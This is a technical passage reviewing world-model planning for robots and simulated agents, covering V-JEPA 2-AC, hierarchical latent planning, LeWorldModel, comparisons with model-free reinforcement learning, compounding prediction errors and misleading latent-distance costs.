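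Researchers trained V-JEPA 2-AC ("AC" stands for "action-conditioned") in two stages. They first trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, with no action data. Parts of each clip were hidden, and the network had to predict the latent representation of the missing parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on under 62 hours of robot video from Droid, a public dataset in which people steer a Franka arm by remote control. Each action is a list of seven numbers that describe how the gripper's position, orientation and opening change. The training used no rewards, task labels or markers of which attempts had succeeded.

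Assran and colleagues then ran the model on Franka arms in two labs that don't appear in Droid, without collecting any data there. They compared it with Octo, a policy that maps camera images and a goal image directly to actions. Each system had ten trials per task in each lab. The average success rates were:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
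| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so small differences mean little, but the gaps in picking and placing are too wide to be luck. They don't show that planning beats reinforcement learning, because neither system in the table learned from rewards. Octo learned by imitation. Its developers trained it on more than a million robot trajectories, and Assran and colleagues fine-tuned it to copy the actions in Droid.

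People also helped the planner with picking and placing by breaking the task into stages, so it only had to find the movements for each one. Besides the final image, it received one image of the gripper holding the object and another of the object near its destination. It worked toward the first of these for four steps, the second for ten and the final image for four.

The planner searched only one action ahead in the runs that Assran and colleagues timed. The cross-entropy method (CEM) tried 800 candidate movements in each of ten rounds and chose the one whose predicted result looked most like the current goal image. This took 16 seconds per action on one graphics processor, or almost five minutes for the 18 steps of a pick-and-place task.

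A planner that used Cosmos, a model that generates video, needed four minutes to choose each action, even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates. It reached target positions in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's preference for predicting representations over generating every detail, at least when a planner has to run the model thousands of times.

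The camera position also mattered, because V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer from the image which way "left" or "forward" is for the robot, and the base of the arm often isn't in view. The results are zero-shot in that the model had no training in the new labs, but Assran and colleagues did try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well across their experiments.

### Planning at two levels

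*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tests the V-JEPA 2-AC planner on a Franka arm without the extra images, giving it only an image of the final state. The planner failed every pick-and-place trial, although it now looked six actions ahead. This is probably because the robot has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. Moving the gripper straight to the destination without the cup may immediately make the scene look more like the goal image, while fetching the cup first makes it look less like it. A planner with a short horizon therefore goes straight to the destination and gets stuck.

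The remedy is to add a second world model that predicts in larger steps. To train it, the researchers pick a few moments, or waypoints, from each recording. An action encoder compresses all the movements between two waypoints into a short list of numbers, called a macro-action, and the high-level model learns to predict the next waypoint from the current one and the macro-action. Both models use the same latent space. At each step, the agent then solves two planning problems:

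high level: choose macro-actions m(1), …, m(H) to minimize ‖ F₂(m; z) − z_goal ‖

low level: choose actions a(1), …, a(h) to minimize ‖ F₁(a; z) − z_sub ‖

Here z is the current latent state, and F₂ and F₁ are the final states that the high-level and low-level models predict. The sub-goal z_sub is the first waypoint in the best high-level plan. It is a latent state that the high-level model predicted, so nobody has to supply an image of it. The low-level planner tries to reach z_sub, the robot acts, and both levels plan again.

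The experiments compared this with a "flat" planner, which has only the low level. In the simulated tasks, they also compared it with HIQL, a reinforcement learning method that has two levels of policy and learns from recorded data.

| Task | Flat planner | Two-level planner | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: pick and place a cup | 0% | 70% | – |
| Robot: pick and place a box | 0% | 60% | – |
| Robot: open and close drawers | 30% | 70% | – |
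| Push a block, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% | 55% |
| Push a block, goal 50 steps away | 55% | 78% | 30% |
| Push a block, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar maze, short route | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Unfamiliar maze, medium route | 84% | 95% | 73% |
| Unfamiliar maze, long route | 44% | 83% | 48% |

The second level helps most when the goal is far away. Without it, the planner does slightly worse on the most distant goals than HIQL, a reinforcement learning method. The size of the gain in the long mazes is uncertain, because the one-level planner reached 63% in a separate comparison of model sizes. Larger one-level models did no better in that comparison, which suggests that the gain comes from the second level and not from the extra parameters.

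The flat planner's world model could predict the necessary movements, but its search couldn't find them without help. When people gave it an image of the grasp as a sub-goal, its success on the robot rose from 0% to 80% for both the cup and the box. The two-level planner also reached 80% with the human sub-goal. With its own sub-goals it reached 70% and 60%, so they are useful but not quite as good.

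Planning at two levels works better partly because it takes fewer predictions, so there are fewer chances for error. To look two seconds ahead, the low-level model may need 16 steps, while the high-level model needs one. The low-level model is more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the high-level model is more accurate beyond about one and a half. The search is also smaller, and in the simulated tasks the two-level planner matched or beat the single-level one with as little as a third of the computing time.

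A macro-action with too few numbers can't represent a workable route, but with too many, the high-level planner starts to propose sub-goals that the low-level planner can reach only by taking a detour. Four numbers worked best for the robot arm.

This is a small version of the trip from New York to Paris that LeCun uses to explain hierarchical planning. The researchers took the robot arm's waypoints from recordings of up to four seconds, choosing them at random or at fixed intervals. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can learn for itself which intermediate stages matter in a task that takes hours.

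### Smaller and broader models

LeWorldModel speeds up planning by describing a whole image with one list of 192 numbers, whereas DINO-WM uses a separate list for each small patch. The predictor therefore has much less to compute. Maes and colleagues measured planning up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, with a complete plan taking less than a second. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours.

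LeWorldModel's success rates vary by task. On the stable-worldmodel platform, it solved 94% of block-pushing problems, compared with 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM. On a task where a simulated arm moves a cube, it solved 72%, compared with 86% for DINO-WM. It did worse than both rivals on the simplest test, in which a point moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect the cause is the SIGReg penalty, which spreads the latent states in every direction even when the scene can change in only a few ways. They also say planning with the model is still limited to short horizons.

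A newer comparison, *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026), is less favorable to LeWorldModel. It trained several world models on the same recordings and tested them with the same planner settings. Over five simulated tasks, LeWorldModel averaged 28.1% and DINO-WM 62.3%. LeWorldModel was behind on all five, with only 59.4% even in block pushing. Lucas Maes, the first author of *LeWorldModel*, is also an author of this paper, so a rival's careless setup is unlikely to explain the low scores. LeWorldModel may do worse because its small encoder, which has seen only the recordings for one task, misses things that DINOv2 learned from millions of varied images.

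LaLa-World itself averaged 72.1%. Most earlier models of this type need separate training for each kind of robot or game, because the same two numbers can mean a distance in one and a force in another. Song and colleagues write the actions as text, such as "move 2 left and 4 up", and build the predictor from a small language model. A single predictor can then learn from seven control datasets, captioned videos and pairs of edited images. LaLa-World showed no clear gain on Droid's real robot recordings, scoring 40.2 against 42.9 for V-JEPA 2-AC, a difference within the margin of error. The Droid score measures how well the planned actions match the recorded ones.

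LaLa-World still searches with CEM and measures the distance to an encoded image of the goal. A user can describe an action in words but has to supply the goal as an image.

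## Does planning need less experience and carry over better to new tasks?

V-JEPA 2-AC and the policy it beat learned partly from different recordings. To test whether planning gets more out of the same experience, researchers have used problems they can solve exactly and small simulated worlds where every method gets the same data.

### Linear systems

The linear-quadratic regulator is a standard problem in control theory. The state x is a list of n numbers, the control input u is a list of d numbers, and the next state is

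x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t)

where w is random noise and the learner doesn't know the matrices A and B. The cost of each step is a quadratic function of the state and the input, so large deviations from zero are especially expensive. In the long run, the best controller simply multiplies the state by a fixed matrix K.

In *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Tu and Recht (2018) first examined how well each approach predicts the long-run cost of a given controller, which is a critic's job. The model-based method fits the dynamics to a recorded run of T steps and computes the cost from the fitted equation. The model-free method fits the cost function directly, using an update related to Q-learning. As the run gets longer, the model-based estimate is always the more accurate of the two. For one family of systems with n state variables, its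 squared error shrinks in proportion to n²/T, compared with n³/T for the model-free method. With ten state variables, the model-free method therefore needs roughly ten times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

They then compared two ways to find a good controller. To keep the problem solvable, they made inputs free and assumed that the right input could cancel the predictable part of the next state. Each learner gets N practice runs of T steps. The model-based learner tries random inputs, estimates A and B, and computes K from them. The model-free learner uses policy gradient, which adds noise to the actions and shifts the policy toward the variations that turned out well. Since a variation can also turn out well by luck, practitioners subtract a baseline, an estimate of the cost to expect anyway. The excess cost over the best controller depends heavily on this baseline:

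| Method | Excess cost after N runs | Runs needed, relative to the first method |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a model and compute the controller | n·d / N | 1 |
| Policy gradient with the exact advantage function | n·d² / N | 3 |
| Policy gradient with the exact value function | T·n²·d / N | 200 |
| Policy gradient with almost no baseline | T²·n³·d / N | 40,000 |

The last column ignores constant factors and assumes ten state variables, three inputs and runs of 20 steps. The advantage function is the difference in cost between a particular input and the controller's usual choice. The calculation assumes the exact advantage and value functions are known, but a real learner would have to estimate them.

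*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) attributes the gap in linear systems mostly to the amount of feedback. At each step, the model learner gets a list of numbers to check its prediction against, while Q-learning gets only one number. This is an exact version of LeCun's argument about information per trial. The argument works well in Tu and Recht's examples because every state variable affects the cost, whereas not every pixel in a video does.

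When an environment has few enough states and actions to list in a table, planning and reinforcement learning need nearly the same amount of experience. According to Tu and Recht, the best guarantees known in 2018 for the two approaches differed by a factor that depended on the length of an episode, but not on the number of states or actions.

### Simple rules and complicated policies

Another argument for planning is that even a world with simple rules may have a best policy too complicated for a neural network to represent. A planner can avoid this problem because it stores only the rules and searches for an action when it needs to act.

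Dong and colleagues constructed such a world. Its state is a number between 0 and 1, written as a row of binary digits. At every step, the digits move one place to the left and the first one drops out. The agent receives a reward whenever the first digit is 1. It can let the digits move unchanged, or give up a little reward to add 1 in a distant place, such as the tenth. The best policy is to look at the eleventh digit, which is about to become the tenth, and add 1 if it is 0.

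The rules are easy to represent, since a graph of the next state against the present one has at most three straight pieces for each action. But as the state rises from 0 to 1, the best action switches back and forth with the eleventh digit, across 2,048 intervals. Each extra digit doubles the number of intervals. Dong and colleagues proved that a network of fixed depth must grow exponentially with the number of digits to earn even 92% of the best possible reward. Looking ahead with a model helps because each extra step of search halves the number of pieces that the critic needs, but it also doubles the number of action sequences if the planner checks them all.

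The difficulty depends on how the agent receives the state. If the digits arrived as separate inputs, the policy would only have to read one of them. A good encoder could therefore remove some of planning's advantage in this example.

The opposite case is just as easy to construct. Suppose a screen in the five-cell corridor displays the next result of a complicated calculation at every step. A model that predicts the robot's whole camera image has to reproduce the calculation, yet the best policy is still to move right. Dong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that part of the state can be arbitrarily hard to predict and have no effect on the reward. JEPAs are meant to leave out such details, but training without rewards provides no information about which details a later task will need.

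A critic is sometimes harder to represent than a policy. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes a world that amounts to a row of lamps. Each action flips two switches, and the agent earns a reward when all the lamps are off. This is possible only if an even number of lamps are on at the start. To judge whether a state has any value, a critic must therefore determine whether the number of lit lamps is odd or even, and a circuit of fixed depth must be enormous to do this for a long row. The policy is simple because it only has to switch off any two lamps that are on.

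*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) extended this to a possible ranking in which the model is easiest to represent, the policy comes next and the value function is hardest. In one of their constructions, finding the best actions means solving a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The rules of the world fit into a small network, but computing the best policy is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also solve thousands of other hard problems. A planner still has to solve the puzzle when it acts.

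All these worlds are artificial, so it matters how often the gap occurs elsewhere. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds whose rules had at most four pieces for each action. In 8.6% of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. The best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of worlds generated with more fluctuating rules. In one of these worlds, a model-free learner with over 16,000 hidden units failed to find a near-optimal policy after a million trajectories. Two methods that used a learned model to train a policy also failed, but searching three steps ahead with a learned model reached a near-optimal reward.

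The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Dong and colleagues looked for the same gap in simulated humanoids, robot arms and a hand that turns a cube, and didn't find it. With enough training, ordinary networks matched the best known performance. Adding a planner to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used model-free method, made learning faster but didn't improve the final result in these tasks. But Zhu and colleagues found that networks approximated the dynamics and rewards of several simulated robots more accurately than they approximated the best value function. That comparison doesn't include the policy, which may be simple even when the value function isn't.

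### Six methods on the same recordings

Sobal and colleagues ran the kind of test needed to check LeCun's claim about transfer. They trained their planner, PLDM, and five policy-learning methods on the same recordings without rewards, then tested all six on 23 datasets in two simulated navigation environments. The simplest of the five, GCBC, imitates the recorded actions for a given goal. GCIQL, CRL and the two-level HIQL use reinforcement learning to train goal-conditioned policies. HILP learns a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states, and trains a policy to move in any chosen direction in that space.

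In the first environment, a dot has to reach a random goal on the other side of a wall with a single door. The main dataset contains 3 million steps in recordings long enough to cross both rooms, and about 35% of them pass through the door. For a harder test, Sobal and colleagues kept the amount of data the same but used only recordings that stayed in one room.

| Method | Success with good data | Success with no recordings through the door |
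|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM (planning) | 79.6% | 34.4% |

The planner came last when good data was plentiful. Sobal and colleagues suspect this is because it learns only how actions change the state, so it benefits less from recordings of efficient movement. A method that trains a policy can also learn which actions tend to lead to the goal.

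When no recording in the training data passed through the door, the planner did better than four of the other methods, although its lead over HIQL was smaller than the variation between HIQL's training runs. The planner failed in almost two-thirds of attempts. HILP succeeded every time, so a model-free method can combine separate experiences into a new route. Sobal and colleagues attribute HILP's success to the structure of its latent space.

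The planner and HILP also worked well when recordings were short. Crossing from one bottom corner to the other takes about 90 steps, so recordings of 16 steps never show the whole trip. The goal-conditioned methods failed with these short recordings because they train on pairs of states and goals from the same recording, which makes distant goals unfamiliar. A world model needs only examples of individual steps, which the planner can chain together. The planner and HILP also performed best when the recorded dot moved at random and mostly stayed near its starting point.

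Planning had its clearest advantage when recorded data was scarce. With only a few thousand steps of data, the planning method, PLDM, reached the goal in almost half of its attempts, more than any of the other methods tested. HILP had a perfect score on the full dataset but needed more data than the other model-free methods.

To test transfer to a different task, Sobal and colleagues reversed the planner's objective so that the dot had to escape from a pursuer that always took the shortest path. For HILP, they reversed the direction given to the policy. The dot escaped more often and stayed farther from the pursuer with the planner than with HILP. The goal-conditioned methods couldn't be used for this task.

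### Unseen mazes

The second environment tests whether the methods can handle a new layout. The agent is a ball that accelerates and rolls through a maze of four by four cells, a quarter to half of which are walls. Each training set has a million steps of random movement, divided among 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts. For the main test, Sobal and colleagues used 40 layouts that were in none of the training sets, with the goal at least three cells from the start.

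Only the planner reliably solved the new mazes, even after training on just five layouts. The other methods did worse as the test mazes became less like the training mazes. Every method could learn the basic task, since each solved at least 97% of problems when the layout never changed.

This result fits the idea that a world's rules can be simpler than its best policy. A wall stops the ball the same way in every maze, but moving a single wall can change the best direction from a given cell. A world model can learn the effect of walls from a few layouts, and a planner can then use the model to find a route. A policy has to work out the route directly from the picture.

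The network's design may have contributed too. For the mazes, PLDM used a small network that represented the latent state as a grid laid out like the maze. Its predictor applied the same local calculation at every point of the grid, which makes it easier to apply what it learns about a wall in one place to walls elsewhere. The experiment didn't give the trained policies a comparable predictor, so it can't separate the benefit of search from the benefit of this design.

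Planning also made evaluation about 100 times slower. In the two-room environment, a 200-step episode took 13.44 seconds with PLDM and 0.12 seconds with GCIQL. Sobal and colleagues suggest training a policy to copy the planner when speed matters, as LeCun's design does.

They also warn that their findings may not carry over to physical robots. The choice of comparison methods is a bigger limitation for LeCun's argument. All five were model-free, so none trained a policy on experience simulated by a world model. The study therefore shows that a world model helps when data is scarce or layouts are new, but not that an agent has to search the model whenever it acts.

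### Replaying experience instead of modeling it

Model-free learners can also learn more from limited experience by storing it and training on it repeatedly, much as the corridor robot replayed its remembered moves. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, argue that this store of experience, called a replay buffer, can do much of what a learned model does.

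If a learned model perfectly reproduces every recorded step, an agent that uses it only to generate practice from recorded states and actions gets the same training examples as an agent that replays the records. An imperfect model will probably give it worse examples. In theory, learning can even become unstable, because the model's errors can lead to states that never occur in the records. The agent never directly corrects its estimates for these states, but it keeps using them to update its other estimates.

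To test the argument, van Hasselt and colleagues compared SimPLe, an agent that trained a policy inside a learned model of Atari games, with Rainbow, a model-free agent with a replay buffer. Both agents had about 100,000 interactions with each game, or two hours of play, and the researchers adjusted a few of Rainbow's settings for the smaller amount of data. Rainbow did better than SimPLe in 17 of 26 games and had a median score about 25% higher. It also used less computation, with 3.2 million replayed steps compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million imagined ones.

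This result counts against some uses of a world model in training, but not against MPC. Van Hasselt and colleagues make an exception for planning forward from the current state, because the buffer usually doesn't contain that exact state and can't show what would follow from an untried action. In a small maze with four rooms, their agent learned faster the further it searched ahead. They add that model errors do less harm in forward planning, because an agent that tries a shortcut that doesn't exist gains real experience that can correct the model.

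Later experiments have given evidence both for and against imagined data. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) studied MBPO, which adds practice steps from a learned model to SAC's stored experience. MBPO without the imagined steps is just SAC, so comparing the two isolates the effect of those steps. The imagined data helped on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a popular collection of tests, but hurt performance on most of 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where on several tasks the agent never improved on a random policy. Both collections use the same physics simulator and include similar robots. The researchers tried several remedies and concluded that the problem was fundamental.

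Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced MBPO's poor performance on these tasks to two faults in how it trained its model. First, a single loss covered both the next state and the reward. The state values were on a much larger scale, so the model learned little about the reward and predicted rewards close to zero. From those predictions, the critic learned to give every action a low value. Second, the model predicted the change in the state instead of the next state itself, which made its predictions less reliable here.

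They put the two predictions on a common scale and had the model predict the next state directly. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had previously failed and kept its advantage in Gym, but neither change was enough alone. The earlier verdict was therefore too pessimistic, though for years nobody noticed faults that could eliminate the benefit of a model. The review *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) still describes replay buffers as competitive with learned models, and sometimes better, in complex environments that are hard to model accurately.

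Replay therefore weakens the claim that an agent needs a world model to learn from little experience. It weakens the claim about transfer less, because a replay buffer contains no steps from a maze the agent has never entered.

### What "zero-shot" leaves out

PLDM solved the new mazes zero-shot, meaning without further training. It still depended on earlier experience and on the work of specifying the task.

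Someone still has to supply a goal or a cost function. In the mazes, PLDM received an observation of the goal state. In the pursuit task, it received the pursuer's position at every step, and the researchers chose to define "escape" as maximizing distance from the pursuer. V-JEPA 2-AC also needed images of intermediate stages. For a task such as tidying a kitchen, many final scenes would be acceptable, and a planner that aims for one particular image may waste effort on details that don't matter. People could instead rate examples and train a cost function on the ratings. The world model would stay the same, but the new task would need its own data.

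The training data also has to cover what the task requires. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, derived a limit on how badly a planner can do with an imperfect JEPA. They define regret as the difference between the best possible chance of reaching the goal and the chance under the planner's chosen actions. For a plan of T steps,

regret ≤ 2 · T · c · √R

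Here R measures how poorly the model fits the data for the action it predicts worst, and c increases when possible starting states are rare in the data. Doubling the length of a plan doubles the limit, and R would have to fall to a quarter of its value to offset that.

The formula gives only a worst-case limit on regret, and because regret can't exceed 1, a limit above 1 guarantees nothing. The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result and that the planner finds the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost, which practical search methods often don't. It also assumes that the planner acts in the environment that produced the training data, so it gives no guarantee for new mazes, even though PLDM did well in them.

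Those mazes were new combinations of familiar parts. The walls, the ball and the effects of its actions were the same as in training, and each training set contained a million steps of experience with them. If some floors had been icy, PLDM would have had to learn how the ball moves on ice before it could plan a reliable route across them.

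## When does planning in a learned model fail?

New recordings would fix PLDM's problem with icy floors, but planners also fail on tasks that their training data covers well. Some of these failures come from the model's predictions, and others come from the cost function or the search that uses those predictions.

### Errors that grow along a rollout

In a rollout, every prediction after the first starts from a slightly wrong state. Suppose each step adds a new error of at most e, and the model multiplies any error already present by at most L. The total is at most e after one step, e + L·e after two, and e + L·e + L²·e after three. After h steps, the series adds up to

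error ≤ e · (L^h − 1) / (L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, the limit is h · e. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derived an early bound of this type, and Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, give a step-by-step proof of the formula above. With e = 0.01, it yields:

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
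| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

Halving e halves every number in the table. Lowering L from 1.1 to 1 cuts the 50-step error by a factor of 23.

Developers can't always lower L, because it partly depends on the physics of the task. A small mistake about the position of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl soon stops mattering, but when a robot is balancing a pole, a small mistake about the angle grows, and an accurate model has to reproduce that growth. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes L above 1 as the norm for chaotic systems and for robots that handle objects.

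Bhand and Joshi measured the growth in their own small models. They ran pairs of latent states through 20 predicted steps and compared the distance between them before and after. At the 95th percentile, the distance grew 2.5-fold for a swinging pendulum and about threefold for pole balancing, or roughly 5 to 6% per step. Adding a training term that penalizes errors over many steps lowered the pendulum figure to 1.7, but no setting brought the figure for either task below 1.

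The formula gives a worst case, since errors can partly cancel, and trained models vary a lot in how far they drift. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) shows sample rollouts from a LeWorldModel-style predictor on simulated robot tasks. Several drift substantially from step 50, and all three from the longest tasks are badly corrupted by step 100. These are only a few examples, from a paper that presents a rival model. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found far less drift in a reproduction of LeWorldModel in the two-room environment. Its error 75 moves ahead was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved, though each prediction covered five moves, so the model ran for just 15 steps. For four-rotor drones, *SkyJEPA* (2026) reports that errors build up more slowly when a model predicts latent states than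 when it predicts the physical state directly.

Because MPC replans from fresh observations, the h in the formula is the planning horizon, not the length of the whole task. But the latent state from which each plan starts can also be wrong. An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, altered camera images without changing the task, for example by blurring them. The encoder then produced a slightly different latent state, and the predictor could amplify the difference until the planner selected another plan. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several ways to reduce compounding error, such as planning at several time scales, and concludes that none of them eliminates it.

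### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

A planner can go wrong even if its model is right on average, because it chooses the plan with the best prediction, which is often one that the model has overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an example from the paper in which three options are each worth exactly 0, and the estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the option that looks best is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

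More options make the disappointment larger. LeWorldModel's planner samples 300 candidates in each round, and with that many options the highest estimate would average about 2.9 if the errors were independent. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate toward the value expected beforehand. The correction requires a measure of how unreliable each prediction is, which a predictor that returns a single latent state doesn't provide.

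Search adds to the problem because a planner also creates new candidates in whatever direction the predictions improve. The predicted cost of a plan a is

C_pred(a) = C_true(a) − ε(a)

where ε(a) is the model's optimism about that plan. A gradient planner can lower the predicted cost by finding better actions or by finding actions about which the model is more optimistic. The gradient doesn't separate the two.

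In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether longer searches produced better plans for a four-legged robot in a simulated maze. The robot planned with H-JEPA, a frozen three-level world model. At each of 720 saved moments, a gradient planner adjusted the robot's actions for up to 90 search steps. The researchers then executed plans from different stages of the search, resetting the simulator to the same state each time. The real squared distance from the sub-goal in latent space fell from 25.3 to 23.0 after 10 search steps and 22.8 after 30, but rose to 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling throughout, and the gap between the predicted and real distances nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

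They also tested whether the model could rank finished plans. At each of 300 states, they executed eight plans from each of three sources:

| Source of the plans | Correlation between predicted and real ranking | How often the model picked the best plan | Real error of its pick | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
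| Learned proposals for the current goal | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Random picks would find the best plan 12.5% of the time, so the model's ranking of heavily optimized plans was worthless. The ranking may have failed partly because the eight plans were about equally good, but that wouldn't explain why the model overestimated them so much. The model ranked recorded actions most accurately, but its picks among them had the worst outcomes because nobody had chosen those actions with the current goal in mind.

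Liu and colleagues address this problem by searching less. They train a generator on recorded movements, treating the state that each movement reached as its goal. When the robot acts, the generator proposes a batch of plans for the current goal, and the frozen world model predicts the outcome of each and picks one. A second version first improves each plan with five gradient steps, using a penalty to keep it close to the original.

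H-JEPA's own planner solved 67.6% of the maze tasks, while executing a single proposal solved 44.7%. When the world model chose among many proposals, success rose to 78.7%. Adding the five gradient steps raised it to 89.1%, with 26 times less computation than the original planner. In a separate test on one of the models, success was 94.7% with two gradient steps and 90.7% with twenty, so longer optimization again didn't help.

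On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, single proposals from the generator solved every problem, while the original planner solved about half. The generator worked as a goal-conditioned policy, so the agent didn't need search. This result favors a learned policy over heavy search, but it isn't a success for reinforcement learning, because the generator learned by imitation, without rewards.

### More accurate models that plan no better

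Training the model for longer may not remove the exploitable errors, because training reduces the average error on recorded actions, while planning depends on how well the model ranks candidate actions, many of which are not in the recorded data. Researchers call this objective mismatch.

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, tested whether more accurate one-step predictions lead to better planning. They trained LeWorldModel for five more epochs (passes through the data) on each of three tasks, with three runs per task. In block pushing, the first epoch cut the one-step prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four epochs cut the error by a further 11%, but success stayed between 93.6% and 94.7%. Over the 15 checkpoints from the first epoch onward, the correlation between error and success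 was −0.010. In the two-room environment, the error fell by 93%, but success changed by less than a percentage point.

Success above 90% leaves little room for improvement, so Cheung and He also measured success separately for starting positions that were rare in the training data. It began at 80%, rose to 89% after one epoch, and was 87.5% after five, so the plateau wasn't simply due to success nearing 100%.

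The tests behind the near-zero correlation could easily have missed a modest relationship. Each evaluation used 50 tasks, which Cheung and He say is too few to reveal differences smaller than 4 to 7 points, and the 15 checkpoints covered only a narrow range of accuracy. On the cube task, changing only the planner's random seed moved one model's score between 58% and 84%. The two-room result is harder to dismiss, because such a large drop in error should have produced a visible gain if prediction had been the main obstacle.

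Singh's comparison of trained models in the two-room environment supports the same conclusion. The model with the lowest one-step error reached 26% of goals 100 moves away, while another with seven times that error reached 80%. Singh had only one training run of each model, and their training settings differed in several ways, but success on distant goals closely followed how well latent distance matched real distance.

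### Distances that ignore walls

Suppose a robot stands 1 meter from a wall, and its goal is directly opposite, 1 meter beyond the wall. The only door is 3 meters along the wall, so the shortest route is about 6.3 meters. The planner has a perfect model and minimizes the straight-line distance to the goal at the end of the rollout.

Walking up to the wall leaves the robot 1 meter from the goal. A plan that goes through the door scores worse unless it covers more than 5.3 meters, so a planner with a 5-meter horizon sends the robot to the wall. Replanning keeps it there, because every plan that heads for the door still ends farther from the goal. A single-level planner controlling a real robot arm can get stuck in the same way on pick-and-place tasks.

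Latent distance can be even more misleading than straight-line distance. Singh compared them in the two-room environment and found that latent distance stopped rising at about 80 units of real distance and fell beyond about 120, so from far away the planner could lower its cost by moving in the wrong direction. In 26 of the 37 failed attempts on distant goals, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started.

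A simple linear formula could recover the agent's position from the latent states almost perfectly. Singh therefore replaced only the cost function, leaving the encoder and predictor unchanged. When the planner compared recovered positions, success on distant goals rose from 26% to 88%. It reached 98% when the planner instead used a small network trained to estimate how many moves separate two recorded images. The network measured physical distance less accurately, but its estimates were 24% higher for states on opposite sides of the wall than for equally distant states in the same room.

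The learned cost worked less well on the weights that LeWorldModel's developers released. Success rose from 14% to 34% with the network and to 70% with recovered positions. The predictor was less accurate with these weights, so its predicted states differed more from encodings of real images, and the network's estimates became unreliable.

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) rules out prediction error as the main cause of planning failure in the two-room environment. Even with the simulator itself as a perfect predictor, the planner reached only 19% of the farthest goals when it used latent distance. It reached all of them when it used distance along a route, measured as the shortest path through a network that connects each recorded latent state to its nearest neighbors. This change added at most 7% to the time per search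 and didn't require retraining the world model.

This cost function helped less when the robot had to handle objects. With the simulator as the predictor, it solved 74% of the farthest cube problems and 36% of the farthest block-pushing problems, compared with 38% and 13% for latent distance. You et al. point out that a gripper a few millimeters from a cube looks almost like one holding it, but only the gripper holding the cube can lift it. A network built from visual similarity may treat the two states as neighbors.

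Latent distance is a useful measure of progress close to the goal. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) reports that several encoders order nearby states reliably, but that by 12 steps along the true route, a lower latent distance is no better than chance at indicating progress.

In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026), the agent first practises in this reliable region close to the goal, where plain latent distance is good enough to guide it. Later images from a successful trip are usually closer to the goal, so Mylonas and Spyropoulos train a small network to give them a lower cost. The agent then starts from farther away and uses the improved cost to collect new trips. In tests where a wall blocked the direct path, success rose from 4 to 22 of 23 cases. The method needs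 practice in the environment and a signal of success, which brings it close to reinforcement learning. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses a learned critic for the same purpose as the cost network.

### Too many sequences to search

With a longer horizon, the planner in the wall example would find the door even with its misleading cost. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, since k possible actions give k^h sequences of length h. Trying just three values for each of the seven numbers in a V-JEPA 2-AC action would give 2,187 possible actions per step and about 50 quadrillion five-step sequences.

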